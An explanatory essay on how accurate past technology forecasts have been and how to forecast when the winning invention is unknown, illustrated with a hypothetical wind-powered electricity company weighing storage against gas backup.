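A list of 100 tasks leaves out whatever its writers failed to imagine. At the end of the year, a separate panel that had not seen the list would therefore need to write down the most important new abilities, so that someone could count how many the list covered. The exercise would also have to continue through at least one change as large as the arrival of reasoning models. Until then, a rule about checkable answers might describe only the training methods that developers happened to use in 2025 and 2026.

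## How to forecast technology when the inventions are unknown

A test like that would take years to give results, but researchers have already scored technology forecasts going back to 1890, and their reviews give some idea of which kinds tend to come true.

In the best-known list, from 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from science and industry rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% earned an average rating of "Okay" or better. Satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers were among the best rated, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

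Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes from their wording that they probably thought 90% to 95% of the hundred would happen. Someone who gave every item a 90% chance would have averaged 1.9 bits of surprise per item, compared with 1 bit for someone who gave every item 50%. Muehlhauser points out that it is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score, because nobody asked other experts about the same innovations in 1967.

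Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then rated how far each had come true. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

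Some of their choices made it easier for the forecasts to score well. They left out statements too vague to judge, such as "growing role of information". They counted a technology as available if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army used it. They also didn't count technologies that arrived without a forecast, which they consider perhaps the most serious limitation of the study. But they made it harder to score well by turning "X is possible if the research goes well" into "X will be available". This removed the forecasters' doubts, so the 76% doesn't show whether the forecasters were as confident as they should have been.

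### Why the scores run from 14% to 76%

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology about every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. But a 2026 study of 647 observations on 167 transport topics in these surveys found an accuracy of only about 25%, according to HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*.

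Transport is part of the reason, since Yokoo also found low success rates in that field. Scoring is another, because the assessors behind the 70% figure gave credit for partial success and didn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as right only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010, for example, had to come true between 2004 and 2016. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were right, and 14% of longer ones. Kott and Perconti's forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead and did far better, but they counted as successes if the technology arrived at any time before 2020. Because the scoring rules differ, the results don't show that military forecasters are five times as good as others.

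It also matters who scores the forecasts. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist rates their own and their colleagues' forecasts about 67% accurate, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. Albright's outside panel gave Kahn and Wiener's forecasts lower scores.

Forecasts about computers and communication did well in nearly all these reviews, even though the scoring rules differed. In Albright's, about 80% of them were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright thinks this is because by 1967 computing power was already rising steadily and its cost was falling, and advises forecasters to look for trends of that kind. The economist John Kay gives a reason not to extend every trend. In *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), he argues that someone in 1966 who expected change to continue at its past pace would have overestimated it in materials,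 transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Asking experts a second time may not improve their accuracy. In the transport study, accuracy fell from 26.4% in the first round to 23.4% in the second.

A technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technologies. Expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy.

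### Naming the function

An imaginary electricity company shows how a forecaster might use these findings. It relies on wind, and wants to know whether it will still need gas power stations for windless weeks after 2036. That question contains three others, which the company should answer separately:

- Will any technology store electricity cheaply for several days? (an aggregate forecast)
- Which technology will it be? (a content forecast)
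- Will gas power stations then close? (an effect forecast)

The aggregate forecast should name the function without specifying the device. In one of their best-rated forecasts, Kahn and Wiener predicted cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Yokoo notes that every early Japanese survey described services such as booking travel or buying goods through a network, though none used the word "Internet". But the 1992 survey also predicted that ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, would connect almost every country by 2004, and another technology overtook it.

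From 1987 to 2005, the same surveys included a topic on large, efficient solar cells made of amorphous silicon. In 2009, assessors judged that such cells had not been achieved, and the next version of the topic no longer specified a material.

A record of a function can span many devices, as the series on light per watt does. In *Anticipating the Next Technology*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) used 800 years of small-arms history to make quantitative forecasts of future capabilities.

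A forecast that names a function can still be unlikely, as a forecast of human hibernation would be. It can also be too vague to be wrong, such as "storage will improve." The company therefore needs a number, a date and somebody to judge the result. For example, an outside engineer could quickly judge whether, by the end of 2036, any supplier was selling equipment that stores electricity for 100 hours at less than $20 per kilowatt-hour of capacity.

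### Ranges from old mistakes

Suppose the cost trend gives a cost of $16 in 2036. For a technology with a long price history, the company could use Farmer and Lafond's error formula to put a range around this figure. For a newer technology, it could collect old forecasts of similar equipment and see how wrong they were.

Suppose the company finds 20 such forecasts, each made ten years ahead. In 16 of them, the actual cost was between 0.6 and 1.6 times the forecast, which gives an 80% range of about $10 to $26 for its own $16 forecast. In 14 of them, the actual cost was at most 1.25 times the forecast. The company's $20 target is 1.25 times its forecast, so it puts the chance of reaching the target at 14 in 20, or 70%.

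The collection has to include equipment that failed, or the range will be too narrow and too optimistic. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the waiting time as often as they underestimated it, so the range should allow for early arrival as well as late. In the Japanese survey of 1992, experts expected 46 developments in the life sciences to happen only after 2010, but 29 of them had happened, at least partly, by the end of 2009.

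### How much to keep for "something else"

Forecasters often have trouble choosing among rival solutions. In the transport study, technologies in the middle of their development, when people were first using them or making early improvements, were the least predictable. One of the researchers suggests that experts could not tell which of several similar solutions would sell, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

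The technology that succeeds may also be one that forecasters never listed. In communication and electronics, Japanese assessors were especially likely to attribute a failed forecast to the arrival of an alternative technology. The economist Michael Mandel, quoted on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, called the smartphone and fracking the two most important innovations of the decade before 2016, and thought few people had predicted either.

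The company estimates that if cheap storage arrives, iron–air batteries have a 50% chance of being the main technology, hydrogen 20% and compressed air 10%. It keeps 20% for "something else" because an unlisted design became the main technology in 4 of its 20 past cases. With only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 35%. Good–Turing estimation would be another way to get the figure for unlisted designs.

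The surprisal of whatever happens can serve as a penalty for the forecast. If an unlisted technology wins, the company's penalty is

$$-\log_2 0.20 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

A rival forecaster who reserved only 2% for "something else" would receive a penalty of 5.6 bits if an unlisted technology won. But reserving more leaves less for the listed technologies, which raises the penalty whenever one of them wins. The table compares three forecasters who divide the remaining probability among the listed technologies in the same proportions. The last column assumes that the company's probabilities are right.

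| Kept for "something else" | Penalty if iron–air wins | Penalty if an unlisted technology wins | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 bits | 5.6 bits | 2.2 bits |
| 20% | 1.0 bits | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 60% | 2.0 bits | 0.7 bits | 2.2 bits |

Reserving far too much probability for unknown inventions is therefore about as bad, on average, as reserving far too little. Reserving too much also makes the forecast less useful, since a company that gave iron–air batteries only a 25% chance would have little reason to train anyone to maintain them.

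Reserving 20% of the probability for unlisted technologies is safer than reserving 2%. The larger share raises the scoring penalty by 0.3 bits when a listed technology wins and lowers it by 3.3 bits when an unlisted one does, so it gives a better average score if unlisted technologies win more than about one time in 12.

### Signs, dates and readers

The company should decide in advance what would change its mind. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) offers three useful terms for this. A measurement of interest is a quantity to track, here the cost per kilowatt-hour of capacity. A signpost is a recognisable future event that people could act on, such as a supplier offering 100-hour storage below $30 with a ten-year guarantee. A signal is a smaller piece of evidence, such as a battery maker placing a large order for iron powder.

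Suppose the company thinks that the signpost has a 60% chance of appearing by 2031 if cheap storage is going to arrive by 2036, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the signpost appears, the chance of cheap storage rises from 70% to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = 0.875$$

If the signpost doesn't appear, the chance falls to about 54%. Writing these figures down beforehand makes it harder to explain away its absence in 2031.

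The company should also update on fixed dates, say every January, because people are slow to reopen a forecast they like. Comparing forecasts from different years can also show whether a goal is getting closer. The Japanese surveys of 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992 all predicted a way to stop cancers from spreading, but each put it between 15 and 21 years ahead, which showed that the goal was not getting closer.

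A forecaster needs to revise forecasts as soon as a major sign appears, as well as on fixed dates. In a survey taken just before February 1997, Japanese experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. That month, Scottish researchers announced that they had already cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way. The survey's next regular update was years away.

Yokoo also concludes from the sheep example that a Delphi survey can hide a minority who know better, because it reports the middle answer. The company should therefore keep each expert's forecast and reasons, and ask about the disagreements.

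Finally, the forecast should state whether the company will publish it and how readers may react. If owners of gas power stations believe a public forecast of 70%, they may stop maintaining the stations, and the company could run short of backup power before the storage exists. The company could publish only the aggregate forecast to avoid steering funders towards one technology.

### The case for forecasting continuously

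American defence and intelligence agencies asked the National Research Council how to foresee disruptive technologies 10 to 20 years ahead. Many existing lists of such technologies came from workshops or surveys of experts, most of them over 40 and from Western, English-speaking countries. The council's committee proposed a "persistent" system that would go beyond yearly updates. It would continuously collect data and forecasts from people of many ages and countries, and revise its predictions as news arrived.

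The committee mainly argues that long-term forecasts go out of date quickly, because one discovery can turn an unlikely technology into a nearly certain one. A continuous forecasting system also gives people more time to prepare. The committee adds that methods based on past data tend to predict gradual change, and that expert consensus is a poor guide to disruption, since a technology is often disruptive because few experts expected it.

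A system that looks for weak signs will raise many false alarms. The National Research Council recommends low thresholds for alerts about high-impact developments and high thresholds for minor ones. For example, if investigating a sign costs $10,000 and an early warning would save $1 million, any sign with more than a 1% chance of being real is worth investigating. At about the break-even point, 99 of every 100 alarms would be false, which an official might mistake for failure.

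The committee also thought that people should judge a forecast by whether the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, another chapter of the report, describes accuracy as desirable but "not necessarily required for a successful forecast". This standard makes sense for warnings. If the electricity company hears that its gas supplier may fail, signs up a second supplier and then never needs it, the warning may still have been worth having.

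### Can anyone check that a forecast was useful?

One objection is that this standard is too lenient. A client may call a forecast useful because it was reassuring or well written. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and a confident but wrong forecast can do harm. Kott and Perconti write that a misleading forecast is worse than none.

The committee partly concedes the point by admitting that people can tell only in hindsight whether a decision was good. It concludes that forecasters must prepare carefully so that decision makers have confidence in their methods. But that confidence is poor evidence that the methods work. Kahn and Wiener's book made Kahn a leader of his profession, but more than half of the hundred innovations it forecast failed to arrive on time.

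The same report contains a better reply. A persistent forecasting system keeps its old predictions, so anyone can later compare them with events. The National Research Council also wants the system's operators to review the disruptions they missed and to ask users how the forecasts affected their decisions. These records would let people check, at least in part, whether the forecasts were useful. A company could also record its plans before it reads a forecast. If the forecast changes the plans, the company can estimate years later what the old and new plans would each have cost.

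One such comparison proves little, because a bad forecast can lead to a good result by luck, but luck matters much less over a hundred decisions. The company could also check whether events it had given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. Forecasts still have to be accurate, but this means giving accurate probabilities for things that affect a decision, unlike the colour of the batteries.

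### Plans that need less prediction

People can also make plans that depend less on knowing the future. The National Research Council writes that early warnings should promote "adaptive investment flexibility", which means being able to redirect money and equipment when new information arrives.

One way is to choose commitments that are easy to reverse. Suppose the electricity company can reserve gas power for the next 20 years at $10 million a year, or for 10 years at $12 million a year with a right to renew at the same price. The long contract costs $200 million whatever happens. The short one costs $240 million if the company has to renew. If cheap storage arrives in time and can do the job for $4 million a year, the short contract and the storage together cost $160 million. Ignoring interest, and with $p$ as the chance of cheap storage, the short contract is better on average when

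$$240 - 80p < 200, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 0.5$$

The company therefore needs to know only whether the chance is above 50%. Its estimate of 70% could be nearly 20 percentage points too high without changing the choice. It also doesn't need to know which storage technology will win.

Spare capacity works in a similar way. The company could buy a larger site and a stronger grid connection than it needs now. Both would be useful for batteries, compressed air or something nobody has thought of, whereas a hydrogen tank would be of little use if the company switched to batteries. The extra land might stand empty for years, so spare capacity is worth buying only if it is cheap compared with finding a new site in a hurry.

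People can also prepare for a class of effects without knowing which invention will cause them. The committee gives the example of GPS, which the US military developed for its own needs and people now use to find lost pets, manage fleets of trucks and hunt for treasure. Nobody could have prepared for each of these uses separately. But a town whose largest employer is a gas power station could set up a retraining fund that pays out if the station closes, whether the cause is a new battery, a new law or cheaper power from abroad.

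Such plans still need some forecasting. The town has to decide whether losing its largest employer is likely enough to save for, and how much to save. It could base both decisions on how often large employers have closed in similar towns. That record already exists, and the town can use it without knowing anything about batteries.
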